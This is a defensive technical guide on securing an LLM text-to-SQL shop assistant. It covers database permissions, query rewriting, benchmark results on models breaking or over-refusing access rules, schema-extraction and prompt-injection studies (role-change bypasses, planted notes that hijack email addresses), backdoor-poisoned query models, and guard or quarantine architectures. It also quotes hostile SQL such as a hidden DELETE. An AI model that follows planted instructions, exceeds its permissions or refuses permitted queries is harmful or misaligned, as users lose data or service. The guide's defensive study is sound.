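| A table has two ordinary policies | A row that satisfies either one is visible | Declare the stricter policy `RESTRICTIVE` |

The developer can find most of them by logging in as customer 5, running `SELECT *` on every table and view, and looking for anything that belongs to someone else.

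Customers lose little flexibility, since they can still ask any question about their own data. The larger drawback is that the database leaves out other customers' rows without warning. If customer 5 asks which coffee sells best, the query counts only customer 5's purchases, and the answer model may present the result as the shop's bestseller. The developer can state the restriction in the answer model's prompt or provide a separate table of public sales figures.

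Row-level security also makes more work for the developer, who has to update the policies as the schema changes. Some databases, including MySQL, don't have it. HeimdaLLM's guide adds that row-level security doesn't stop commands such as `DROP TABLE`, and it advises against any measure that is incomplete on its own. That advice seems wrong, because the shop can combine row-level security with a read-only account, which stops `DROP TABLE`. The guide instead recommends private copies and the analysis of parsed queries, which is what the HeimdaLLM tool does.

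### Filtering and rewriting queries

The executor can also inspect the query before sending it. A statement filter parses the SQL and accepts only a single `SELECT`. It has to examine the whole parsed tree, because in PostgreSQL a deletion can hide inside a query that looks like a harmless count:

```sql
WITH gone AS (DELETE FROM orders RETURNING *)
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM gone;
```

The outermost statement here is a `SELECT`, but running it empties the table. Functions can also do harm without changing data. For example, `pg_sleep(999999)` occupies a connection for more than eleven days unless something interrupts it. A list of permitted functions blocks such calls, but it also rejects some legitimate queries. According to HeimdaLLM's guide, SQL is so complex, and each database has so many quirks, that determined attackers may find queries the filter's author didn't foresee. The filter is therefore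 best used with a read-only account, which would refuse the deletion even if the filter missed it.

A rewriter goes further and changes the query so that it obeys the rules. This is useful for databases without row-level security. The obvious method is to add the customer filter at the end, but it fails on a query such as this one:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2026-07-01' OR total > 50
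AND customer_id = 5;   -- added by the executor
```

SQL evaluates `AND` before `OR`, so the added line restricts only the second condition, and the query returns every customer's orders since July. A safer method replaces the table itself. *Scalable Enforcement of Fine Grained Access Control Policies* (2025) describes a system called Sieve that puts the permitted rows in a `WITH` clause and points the original query at that clause. Applied to the turnover query, the method gives:

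```sql
WITH permitted_orders AS MATERIALIZED (
  SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 5
)
SELECT SUM(total) FROM permitted_orders
WHERE order_date >= '2026-07-01'
  AND order_date < '2026-10-01';
```

The first part selects customer 5's orders from all years. The second part is the model's query with only the table name changed, and it adds $40, $60 and $60 to get $160. Any conditions the model writes apply only to rows that have already passed the customer filter.

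`MATERIALIZED` forces PostgreSQL to work in that sequence. Without it, the database may merge the two parts and test the model's conditions on other people's rows first. A condition that divides by `total - 75` would then fail if any customer had a $75 order, and the error would reveal that the order exists. PostgreSQL's row-level security guards against this automatically.

The rewriter must replace every mention of `orders`, including those in subqueries, and block views that read the table indirectly. It must also avoid slowing queries down, so Sieve chooses filters that the database can look up in an index.

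Rewriting can also enforce rules that row-level security can't express. *Data Flow Control* (2026) presents a rewriter called Passant, whose output runs on any database system. The rewritten query computes the quantities needed to check a rule, discards result rows that break it, and leaves the added quantities out of the final result. For example, a company could use this to release average salaries only for groups of at least five people. The rewritten query would count the people in each group, drop groups smaller than five, and return the remaining averages without the counts.

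### Fixed queries in place of free SQL

The strictest option takes SQL away from the model. The developer writes a set of queries in advance, with blanks for the values that vary:

```sql
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = :session_customer
  AND order_date >= :start_date
  AND order_date < :end_date;
```

The model chooses a query by name and supplies the two dates, and the executor fills in the customer number. The query is parameterised, so none of these values can act as a command. The developer can rule out the faulty join by testing the query with an order that contains two products. The model can still choose the wrong query or dates, but these choices are few enough to log and review.

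Fixed queries are the least flexible option. A customer who asks in which month they spent most on coffee gets no answer until someone writes a query for it. HeimdaLLM's guide argues for free SQL on these grounds, because each new form or report otherwise needs its own interface, database code and tests. For the shop, a mixture makes sense. Any figure that decides a refund should come from a fixed query, while casual questions about past purchases can go to free SQL under row-level security. The developer can then write new fixed queries for the questions customers ask most often.

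### Access rules in the prompt

A developer could instead describe the user's permissions in the prompt and rely on the query model to follow them. Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, measured how well this works. They used the questions and databases from three existing benchmarks: BIRD, LiveSQLBench and Spider, an older and easier set than Spider 2.0. For each database, a language model inferred what kind of organisation would use it, then proposed job roles with permissions for particular tables, columns and operations. Automatic checks rejected role sets that were nearly identical or that permitted almost everything. Four people with database experience then reviewed each set, and at least three had to approve it. Of the 53 sets, 28 passed at the first attempt.

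Pairing each question with each role gave 21,502 test cases over 53 databases. To decide whether a request was permissible, a program listed every table, column and operation in the benchmark's gold query and compared the list with the role's permissions. The tested model saw the question, the schema, the role and its permissions, and had to return either SQL or a refusal. Fei and colleagues sort the results into six categories:

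| Outcome | Should the role get an answer? | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | wrote a compliant query with the right result |
| Wrong | yes | wrote a compliant query with a wrong result |
| Over-refusal | yes | refused |
| Proper refusal | no | refused |
| Violation correct | no, or the query itself broke the rules | wrote a query whose result matched the gold query's |
| Violation wrong | no, or the query itself broke the rules | wrote a query whose result did not match |

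The violation rate is the share of all cases in the last two categories. The main measure of usefulness, Safe-EX, counts only requests that deserve an answer:

Safe-EX = correct outcomes ÷ requests that the role's permissions allow

Fei and colleagues ran each model five times with randomly chosen roles and averaged the results. The table gives percentages for five of their thirteen models.

| Model | Violations: Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench | Safe-EX: Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
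|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 17.8 | 67.6 | 59.3 | 28.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 80.5 | 64.7 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 2.1 | 8.8 | 26.8 | 75.6 | 56.7 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 | 21.2 | 35.3 | 80.3 | 66.6 | 16.2 |
| Snowflake Arctic-R1-7B | 48.7 | 65.1 | 82.0 | 76.3 | 61.2 | 10.9 |

The last model is a small one that Snowflake, a data-platform company, trained specifically for SQL. About 65% of the BIRD cases called for a refusal, and the model's violation rate was 65.1%, so it apparently wrote a query for nearly every request. GPT-5's violation rate on BIRD was 10.5%, so it failed on up to one in six of the requests it should have refused.

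Fei and colleagues recommend Safe-EX as a single number for both safety and usefulness, but it leaves out requests that a model should refuse, so a model can ignore the permissions and still score well. In the table, the Snowflake model scores higher than GPT-5 on BIRD, 61.2% to 59.3%, although it violated the rules six times as often. A team should read Safe-EX alongside the violation rate.

The violation rate overstates how much data would leak. It includes queries that read only permitted columns when the model should have refused because the gold query needed a forbidden column. About two-thirds of GPT-5-mini's violations on BIRD were of this kind. These queries usually give the wrong answer but reveal no forbidden data. Gold queries are also often wrong, as the previous section showed, so some of the labels must be wrong too.

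Violations rose with the number of joins and the difficulty of the question. On BIRD, GPT-5's violation rate was 9.4% for simple questions and 13.3% for challenging ones. The test closest to the shop's situation is a small supplementary study of 298 cases in which roles could see only certain rows. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.2% of these cases and wrongly refused in 9.2%. A 2.2% violation rate is too high for a shop that handles thousands of questions a day.

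All the models in the table date from 2025, and later ones may well do better. In *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026) tested the slightly newer Claude Opus 4.5 with rules about how a query may use each column. The model broke the rules in 20.4% of cases on Spider questions and 17.8% on BIRD questions. These rules are more intricate than those of Fei and colleagues, so the figures can't show whether models got better or worse, but they give no reason to think the problem had gone away by the end of 2025.

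### Why a compliant model is still useful

Fei and colleagues argue that the model's own compliance with access rules matters even when the database enforces them, because the two solve different problems. In their example, a sales analyst who may read the sales table but not the employees' departments asks which departments have the highest average revenue per employee. The model writes a sensible query and the database rejects it, which protects the data but leaves the analyst without an answer or an explanation.

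A database can only accept or reject the query it receives. It can't check whether a different, permitted query would have answered the question, or whether the model has refused a request it should have answered. Fei and colleagues therefore want deterministic enforcement in the database, and use their benchmark to measure how useful a model remains under it. This division of labour is sound, and it means a team can tolerate a fairly high violation rate if the database blocks every violation, because each one then causes a failed request instead of a leak.

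*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to make models comply with database permissions. The researchers gave each database four roles, from an administrator who could read everything to an outsider who could read a few harmless tables, and wrote the permissions as PostgreSQL `GRANT` statements. In the first design, one model decided whether to answer and wrote the SQL. In the second, one model wrote the SQL and another checked it against the permissions. In the third, the researchers trained a model on examples of permitted and forbidden requests.

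The refusal scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of refusals that were justified with the share of forbidden requests that the model refused, and 1 is perfect. Adding a checker raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, from 0.80 to 0.88 on Spider and from 0.70 to 0.85 on BIRD. Training transferred poorly to data unlike what the model had seen. A model trained on Spider scored 0.93 on Spider and 0.66 on BIRD.

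Every design had trouble with long permission lists. With the checker, 5.5% of forbidden requests on BIRD got through when the list was about 2,700 characters long, 17.3% when it was about 8,000 and 33.0% when it was about 22,700. Large companies have the longest lists, so they would get the least protection. Klisura and colleagues also found that smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query anyway, so an executor that searches the model's output for SQL would run the query despite the refusal.

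An experiment by Fei and colleagues shows the opposite danger. After they trained one small SQL model on Spider, its violation rate there fell from about 50% to 5.6%, but the model had mostly learned to refuse more often. It refused legitimate requests in 20.4% of all cases, and its Safe-EX on BIRD fell from 38% to 17%.

Miyamoto and colleagues enforce access rules while the model is writing the query. A language model produces text by scoring every possible next token and choosing among those with high scores. Wherever the query needs a column name, their program sets the scores of forbidden columns to minus infinity, so the model can't choose them. The rules depend on how the query uses the column. For example, a salary column marked "aggregate only" may appear inside `AVG(salary)` but not in a list of individual salaries.

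Constrained decoding produced no violations with any of the three open-weight models tested, and up to 88.7% of requests resulted in a compliant query that ran. A compliant query could still give the wrong answer, and the largest model got the right result for 48.2% of the answerable questions from Spider and 18.2% of those from BIRD. The method needs access to the model's internal scores, which rules out most commercial models, and it doesn't support some common parts of SQL, including `WITH` clauses. A team using a commercial model can get the same guarantee more simply by parsing the finished query and refusing to run it if it breaks a rule. Constrained decoding is worth its extra complexity only if it turns enough of those refusals into useful answers.

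### Working out a secret from permitted answers

All these measures check one query at a time, so they miss the leaks Wang and colleagues warn of, in which a user combines the answers to several permitted queries. Suppose a company's analysts may see average salaries but no individual ones. An analyst asks for the average in a team of ten and gets $50,000, then asks for the average without the manager and gets $49,000. The analyst can now calculate that the manager earns $59,000.

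| Group | People | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole team | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Team without the manager | 9 | $49,000 | $441,000 |
| Difference | 1 | | $59,000 |

Together, the two queries reveal that the manager earns $59,000, although both obeyed the rule about averages and would also pass a rule that requires groups of at least five people. Ordinary permissions don't prevent this leak because they specify only which data an account may use in a query, without tracking what the user already knows or what a new answer would add.

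Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAFENLIDB*, trained models to notice such sequences. To create training examples, a larger language model chose information to keep secret in a collection of artificial databases, such as which students have a learning disability. It then wrote series of queries that reveal the secret indirectly. One series might list all students and then those without a learning disability, which reveals who has one. For contrast, the larger model changed a crucial query in some series so that the attack no longer worked. It also wrote out the reasoning for each case, first about whether the latest question was safe and then about how to write the SQL.

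Liu and colleagues trained two small models on this material in two stages. The models first imitated the written reasoning, then produced several answers to each question and learned to prefer those with both the right safety decision and the right SQL. If a rejected answer got only one part wrong, the researchers replaced its correct part with the matching text from a preferred answer. The two answers then differed only in the mistake, so the models could learn to avoid it without unlearning the part they had got right.

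The test was to say whether answering a question would leak a secret, given the conversation so far:

| Model | SecureSQL | ShieldSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before training | 54.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 8B after training | 64.4% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.2% | 79.1% |

The detector's 84.6% on ShieldSQL probably overstates its performance, because that benchmark's 540 conversations, which cover nine types of attack, came from the same process that generated the training data. On SecureSQL, an earlier benchmark that did not come from this process, it scored 64.4%, not far above the 50% or so that guessing would achieve. Three conventional rule-based checks did even worse on SecureSQL, scoring between 35% and 41%. A trained detector like this can alert a reviewer to suspicious conversations, but it is much too unreliable to be the only protection for salary data.

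### What query budgets and noise would cost

Stronger protection limits the information that leaves the database. The simplest form is a limit on the number of questions each user can ask. In the salary example two questions were enough, so preventing the leak would mean allowing only one question per user, which would make the assistant useless. A more selective rule refuses any average whose group differs from an earlier one by fewer than five people. That blocks the subtraction but also ordinary work, such as comparing a team's average before and after a new person joined. The rule also requires the system to store every user's past queries, and two colleagues can defeat it by asking one question each.

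The alternative is to add random noise to the answers. The attacker multiplies the first average by ten and the second by nine, which multiplies the errors too. If each average is wrong by up to $500, the calculated salary is wrong by up to 10 × $500 + 9 × $500 = $9,500, and the attacker learns only that the manager earns between $49,500 and $68,500. An honest analyst sees an average that is off by at most about 1%. But if the system draws new noise each time, the attacker can repeat both questions many times and average the errors away, so noise needs a budget as well.

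*Differential privacy* turns this into a guarantee. It scales the noise to how far one person could change the answer, and a parameter ε sets the strength of protection, with smaller values giving more. If salaries can range from $0 to $200,000, one person can move the average of ten people by up to $20,000. At ε = 1, the standard method then adds an average error of about $20,000, which is too large for the figure to be useful. For 10,000 people, the average error is about $20. If ten questions split the same total ε equally, each answer has ten times the error.

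Noise therefore barely distorts statistics about large groups but can make those about small groups useless. Liu and colleagues also object that it lowers the accuracy of text-to-SQL systems. The shop's customers need exact figures, such as how much they have spent. Their queries don't need noise, because a customer who can query only their own rows can't work out anyone else's data by subtracting one total from another. The shop should consider noise for the tool its own analysts use.

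### Reconstructing the schema through questions

Questions can also reveal how the database is organised, because the SQL that the query model writes contains table and column names from the schema in its prompt. If the assistant displays that SQL, an outsider can use it to work out the schema. In *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities*, Klisura and Rios (2024) sent each query model 50 inputs, a mix of questions about the schema and random strings of characters. GPT-4 guessed the schema from the resulting queries and wrote 30 more questions to fill the gaps. After one such round, it produced a final list of tables, columns and data types.

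They also scored the lists by F1, which here combines the share of guessed names that were real with the share of real names that the attack found. Against GPT-4, the attack scored 0.97 for table names on Spider and 0.94 on BIRD. When it also had to match columns to tables, it scored 0.86 on Spider and 0.35 on BIRD, but raising the number of initial inputs from 50 to 300 lifted the BIRD score to 0.60. These databases average only five to seven tables, and a large company's schema would take longer to recover.

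Klisura and Rios then told the model to answer "N/A" to nonsense and to questions about the schema. This almost stopped an attack that used only random strings, reducing its score for table names on Spider from 0.65 to 0.01. Against the full attack, the score fell only from 0.97 to 0.77. Most of the full attack's follow-up questions sound like ordinary ones, such as which courses students are taking, so the model can't refuse them without also refusing real users.

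The names can leak from the prompt without a query ever running, so database permissions don't help. The shop can avoid most of the problem by not showing customers the SQL or the database's error messages. Klisura and Rios also recommend giving the model only the parts of the schema that the user may access, so that no other names can leak.

Following that recommendation can increase violations. When Fei and colleagues removed forbidden tables and columns from the prompt on BIRD, the violation rate of one DeepSeek model fell from 49.9% to 40.1%, but GPT-5-mini's rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. Models that could no longer see the forbidden column often guessed its name or used a permitted column in its place instead of refusing. The database blocks the guesses, but queries that use a substitute column run without an error and give the user a wrong answer. A team that hides part of the schema should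 therefore also tell the model that the schema it sees is incomplete and that it should refuse when nothing there fits the question.

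## Keeping hostile text from steering the models

Row-level security can't keep out a hostile note that a stranger has attached to customer 5's own order. The shop's contact form accepts any order number, and the numbers run in sequence, so one person could attach the same note to hundreds of orders.

### What hostile text can do at each stage

According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), injected text can influence which function a tool-using model calls, which arguments it supplies, and how it interprets earlier results. In the shop, the possible damage depends on which model reads the text and who wrote it.

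| Model | Hostile customer in the chat | Hostile note in `support_notes` |
|---|---|---|
| Query model | Queries for other people's data, or commands that change tables | No effect on the first query, but possible control of later ones if the model sees the results |
| Action model | A refund for an order that isn't a duplicate | A refund of the wrong order or amount, or no refund because the note claims that staff have already paid it |
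| Answer model | A false or embarrassing statement in the shop's name | A fraudulent web address in the reply to an innocent customer |

If the developer includes sample rows in the query model's prompt, a hostile note can affect the first query as well. Indirect injection can also let a hostile customer exceed the permissions of their own login, because their note can influence queries and calls that run with the permissions of whoever asks about the order.

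### Attacks on seven models and five applications

Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues tested both kinds of injection in detail in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, a 2025 conference paper. They built a small job marketplace with a chatbot, whose database account could read and change every table. The chatbot used GPT-3.5 through LangChain and came in two versions, a chain that ran one query per question and an agent that could run several. They tried each attack 20 times.

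With LangChain's standard prompt, the chatbot ran whatever query the user asked for. Attackers could still get around rules added to the prompt. A rule against changing data withstood a simple request to ignore it but failed when the attacker assigned the model a new role. A rule to return only the current user's data failed when the attacker claimed to be someone else. Both bypasses worked in all 20 attempts.

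One indirect attack was the planted job advertisement from the first section, which leads the chatbot to report that there are no jobs. It worked every time on the chain and 60% of the time on the agent. The other attack also used planted text but needed several queries, so it worked only on the agent. When a user asked an ordinary question, the planted text led the agent to replace that user's email address with the attacker's and then run the expected query, so the reply looked normal. The attacker could then reset the password and take over the account.

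The researchers repeated the tests on six more models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Two of the seven models tested were too unreliable to run the agent. Every attack worked on the other five, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the email address but failed to hide the change. Attacks on GPT-4 had to be more elaborate than those on the others.

Two outside security analysts then spent up to three hours on each of five open-source applications. They succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of application, model and attack that made sense to try. A small language model trained to write attacks succeeded in 11.

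Two of the applications had limits in their code that blocked entire classes of attack, regardless of wording, though neither limit prevented false answers. Dataherald refused to run any query that changes data, which prevented both direct writes and writes triggered by planted text. Na2SQL ran exactly one query per request, so planted text could never trigger a second query, but direct writes still worked.

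The read-only account from the previous section already gives the shop the same protection as Dataherald's limit. To match Na2SQL's limit, the shop must also stop the query model from writing any query after it has seen stored text. The developer should check the retry loop from the section on query errors, because when PostgreSQL can't convert text to a number, it quotes the text in the error message. Part of a hostile note could reach the query model that way.

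### Evidence from newer models

The seven models date from 2023, so the success rates are weak evidence about assistants in 2026. In their 2026 article, Pedro and colleagues discuss the same tests and warn against relying on the greater resistance of models like GPT-4, because determined attackers still got through. They also cite public vulnerability records for popular frameworks that ran model-written SQL with little filtering. In some of these cases, attackers could bypass a tool's supposed read-only restriction. Reports of companies losing a database this way remain rare, which Pedro and colleagues attribute partly to limited disclosure.

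*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) tested seven models in April 2026 in an assistant for a concert-ticket site. The assistant's only tool fetched web addresses. The attacks were meant to make the assistant contact an internal administration service that could list or delete users. The study tested web requests rather than SQL, but hostile text reached the tool by the same two routes, the chat and stored data.

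With an ordinary prompt, at least one of the four direct attacks worked on each of the seven models except Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A stricter prompt with a list of permitted addresses stopped the direct attacks on every model.

The stricter prompt was less dependable against a hostile review stored in the site's database. The attack's success on GPT-oss 120B fell from 5 of 10 attempts to none, but on Llama 3.3 it rose from 6 to 10. The researchers had also changed the review to claim that the list of permitted addresses had been extended, so the stricter prompt may not have caused the rise. The result does show that a claim in a stranger's review can override Llama's own instructions. The review never worked on the other five models.

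Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also found that techniques like those of Pedro and colleagues no longer worked on the newer models, though they did not try to improve the techniques. Newer models are clearly harder to attack, but 0 successes in 10 attempts is weak evidence of safety. An attack that works 26% of the time would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), and these ten attempts were all part of one conversation. The section after next covers the data-agent attacks of Wang and colleagues, also from 2026.

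### Query models with a hidden trigger

Hostile text can also affect the query model through its training data, before the shop installs the model. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?*, trained models on pairs of questions and queries, a few of which they had poisoned. In each poisoned pair, the question contained an inconspicuous trigger, such as slightly unusual punctuation, and the query did something harmful. This training gives the model a *backdoor*, meaning that it handles ordinary questions normally but writes a harmful query when a question contains the trigger.

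The researchers poisoned the training data so that the model would disable the query's filter, add a condition that is always true, make the database wait, or append a second statement that deletes a table. In one experiment they added about 31 poisoned pairs to 7,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 0.44%. T5-Base, a small model with 220 million parameters, then disabled the filter for 79.41% of the test questions that contained the trigger. At a rate of 0.11%, the attack failed completely.

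Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 61.5% for the clean model to 56.3% at the 0.44% poisoning rate, but only to 60.9% with ten times as much poisoned data. A team that downloads a poisoned model has no clean copy to compare it with, so it would be unlikely to notice either drop. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters and came from a family built to detect unsafe content, yet one attack on it succeeded 80% of the time. Lin and colleagues did not test any model close in size to the leading commercial ones.

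A good benchmark score is no evidence that a downloaded query model is free of backdoors, because benchmark questions don't contain the text that triggers them. Verifying the file's checksum will reveal whether someone has replaced the model since its release, but not whether it was poisoned before release. Training a model in-house avoids that problem only if the team has checked the training data, since an attacker can also publish a poisoned dataset.

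Two tools that check SQL for style and errors missed every malicious query in the study. We can infer little from this about the security filters in the previous section, which would reject an appended second statement. If the model disabled its own customer and date conditions, row-level security would still return only customer 5's orders, but from all years. The total would be wrong, but nobody else's data would leak. A shop that uses a downloaded model should therefore set up these database restrictions before connecting the model.

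### Detecting hostile text with a second model

Pedro and colleagues tested four defences on their chatbot. The previous section explained how the first two work.

| Defence | Attacks it stopped | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only `SELECT` queries | Direct and planted writes | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Rewrite queries to cover only the user's own rows | Reading other users' data | 1.87 milliseconds |
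| Put the user's own data in the prompt beforehand | Reading other users' data | Longer prompts |
| Have a guard model check the query results | Planted false answers and planted writes | Roughly 1 to 2.5 seconds |

Only the *guard model*, a separate model call that looks for hostile instructions, stopped false answers. In this design, it had no access to the database and received the query results before the main model did. If it found something suspicious, the software stopped the request.

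GPT-3.5, acting as the guard, caught 55% of 60 hostile texts that the analysts had written when it received only the query results. It caught 88% when it also received the user's question, and 100% when it had to write down its reasoning first. On a larger set of 1,120 texts, most of them variations that a language model had produced, the final version caught all but five (99.55%). It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results that GPT-4 had invented.

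These results probably make the guard look better than it would be in the shop. The analysts had written their texts to fool the chatbots, whereas a real attacker would also try to fool the guard. That attacker could open an account, place a cheap order, attach notes to it and see which ones affected the reply. If each new wording had an independent 0.45% chance of getting past the guard, the chance that at least one of 200 wordings would succeed is

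1 − 0.9955²⁰⁰ ≈ 59%.

False alarms are also likely to be more common with real notes. Customers often write instructions to staff, such as a request to disregard an earlier message, and a guard could easily mistake these for an attack. Even on the invented results, 150 checks without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2%. At 10,000 requests a day, that rate would block about 200 innocent customers a day.

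The guard took 147 seconds to check the 60 hostile texts, or about 2.5 seconds each. The researchers cut this to 1.1 seconds by running a small, fast classifier first and calling the language model only if the classifier found nothing. (The 2026 article gives an average of 0.43 seconds, which doesn't fit these totals.) But this saves time only on hostile text. The classifier finds nothing in a harmless note, so the language model has to run as well, and ordinary customers would wait the full 2.5 seconds. A current model may well be faster.

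Other guards work earlier in the pipeline. Chafik, Ezzini and Berrada (2025), in *Enhancing security in text-to-SQL systems*, trained one classifier to recognise malicious questions and another to recognise malicious SQL, using more than 10,500 labelled pairs. They report a 70% improvement in security over a text-to-SQL model on its own. Because both classifiers run before the database returns anything, they can't catch hostile text in a stored note, though they may catch an attack by a customer.

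### Fixing the plan before any model reads the data

A guard has to detect hostile text to stop it. Structural defences instead arrange the pipeline so that the text can't affect certain decisions, even if it goes undetected. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

One of these designs is *plan-then-execute*. A model writes the complete list of steps from the user's request alone, and software then carries them out. For customer 5, the plan might be:

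1. Add up the orders from July to September.
2. List those orders with their items and notes.
3. Identify the duplicate.
4. Refund that order, once.
5. Draft the reply.

The models first read a hostile note after step 2, when the plan is already final, so the note can't add a second refund or a change of email address. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) also recommends limiting the functions available at each step. The shop's refund function would then be available only during step 4.

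The plan doesn't protect the data that passes from one step to the next. If a model identifies the duplicate by reading the notes, a hostile note could cause it to pick order 101, and step 4 would refund the wrong order while still following the plan. Fixed plans also handle unexpected results poorly. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest letting the planner revise its plan when a step fails, but hostile text can influence the new plan if the planner reads the query results while revising. It is safer to write the likely exceptions into the original plan, such as what to do if there is no duplicate.

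Plan-then-execute assumes the person making the request is honest. A hostile customer can ask for a harmful plan, so the shop still needs the database permissions from the previous section and the checks on function calls in the next one.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a partial defence against hostile customers, which they call context minimisation. Once a model has turned the customer's message into a query, the software removes the message from later prompts. In their example, a car buyer tries to talk a chatbot into a large discount, but the model that writes the quote receives only the current offers. The answer model therefore no longer has the customer's exact request, but the shop could give it a short description from a fixed list, such as "total spending for a period".

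### Letting only code read the rows

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their designs to an agent much like the shop's assistant. Their agent writes SQL, analyses the results in Python and decides whether it needs more data. They start from a version with full access to the database and the Python interpreter, then consider three changes.

The first is to keep query results away from the models entirely. A model writes the SQL and the analysis code in advance, and only the code processes the rows. In the shop, the action model could write this program after seeing the question and the schema, but no data:

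```python
orders = run(orders_query)        # does not read support_notes
spent = sum(o.total for o in orders)
copy = find_duplicate(orders)
if copy and not already_refunded(copy.id):
    refund(copy.id, copy.total)
```

The developer supplies the functions. `find_duplicate` compares the orders' items, totals and times, and `already_refunded` queries the payment provider instead of relying on staff remarks. With the sample data, the program calculates $160 and refunds $60 for order 103. A hostile note has no effect because neither the program nor the model that wrote the program reads it.

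The drawback is that the agent can no longer look at the results and judge whether they answer the question. It can still write one query and analyse or plot the result. In the shop, no model would see the four joined rows behind the mistaken $200 total, so the checks on the query itself become more important.

The second change is to run the generated Python in a sandbox. A hostile customer can still influence the code through the question, and a sandbox limits what that code can reach. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues see no loss of usefulness from sandboxing, but note that data can still leak through the results.

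The third change is to check what passes between the components. They consider it impractical to ask the user to approve every transfer, because the number of requests grows with every query and retry. Guard models can do the checking automatically, but with the misses and false alarms already described.

### Quarantined models for free text

Some requests depend on what a note says. Suppose customer 5 asks the shop to reopen any complaint that staff haven't answered. No column records whether staff have answered a complaint, so a model has to read the notes, but it doesn't have to be the model that can reopen complaints.

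The dual-model pattern from the first section handles this in four steps:

1. The executor stores each note under a name, such as `note_1`, and shows the privileged model only the names.
2. The privileged model asks a quarantined model whether `note_1` contains an unanswered complaint.
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the note. The software accepts only "yes" or "no" as its output.
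4. The privileged model reads that one word and decides whether to reopen the complaint.

A hostile note can make the quarantined model give the wrong answer, but it can't pass instructions to the privileged model. The software can use a separate call for each note to keep one from affecting the verdict on another. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this map-reduce, after a method of dividing large computations into independent parts.

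This is safe enough if the shop can tolerate a wrong answer. Reopening a complaint by mistake takes a few minutes of staff time. A yes-or-no answer about whether staff have approved a refund is riskier, because anyone could falsely claim approval through the contact form. The payment provider's records and a structured approval field are better evidence.

### Tracking where data came from

Developers can lose track of which prompts contain untrusted text as a pipeline grows. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that keeps track for them. It attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it.

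When the system combines data, it also combines the labels. The result is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. In the shop, customer 5 and the staff may read order 103, while only the staff may read an internal remark about it. The permitted readers of a summary of both are

{customer 5, staff} ∩ {staff} = {staff}.

Before each function call, ordinary software checks the labels against the shop's rules. One rule might allow a refund only if the model chose the function and its arguments from trusted data. Another might allow a message only if every recipient has permission to read all of it. If a hostile note has influenced the choice of refund, the software blocks the call without having to recognise the note as hostile.

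Used alone, this method is too strict, because reading one note makes the rest of the conversation untrusted and blocks every later refund. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted text with a named variable, as in the dual-model pattern, and leaves trusted data visible. The model can read the variable, which makes the conversation untrusted, or send it to a quarantined model. The labels also record the type of each answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so the rules can let it influence more actions than free text.

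An earlier system, CaMeL, also combines the dual-model pattern with tracking. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL's custom interpreter runs the privileged model's plan, tracks the origin of each value and checks the rules before every call. The paper also reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, with little loss of task performance.

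Costa and colleagues also tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. They used GPT-4o and measured how many attacks succeeded and what share of tasks each design completed when not under attack.

| Design | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
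| Ordinary agent with label rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without label rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

A simpler method had the model choose at the start which tools it needed and switched off the rest. It still let 20 attacks through, because an attacker can misuse a tool that the task requires.

The label rules stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues counted, but the agent completed fewer tasks. In the bank setting, which is the closest to issuing refunds, FIDES completed 52.5% of tasks, compared with 98.8% for the unprotected agent. Some of that loss is intentional, because several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused the names of variables or called tools it didn't need. With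 o1, an early reasoning model, completion in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%, so the loss would probably be smaller with current models.

The zeros also depend on what counts as an attack. Costa and colleagues excluded cases where the hostile text changed only what the user read, without triggering a forbidden call or leaking data. A note that puts a fraudulent web address in the reply to customer 5 would be one of these cases, so a shop with a perfect score on this test could still send its customers to that address.

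### Text that the answer model has to read

No structural defence can remove this last risk completely. If customer 5 asks what the notes on order 103 say, some model has to read them to summarise them. Costa et al. give the example of an assistant that summarises emails and sends the summary to a colleague. If a quarantined model reads the emails, a hostile one can't change who receives the summary, but it can still make the summary empty or false.

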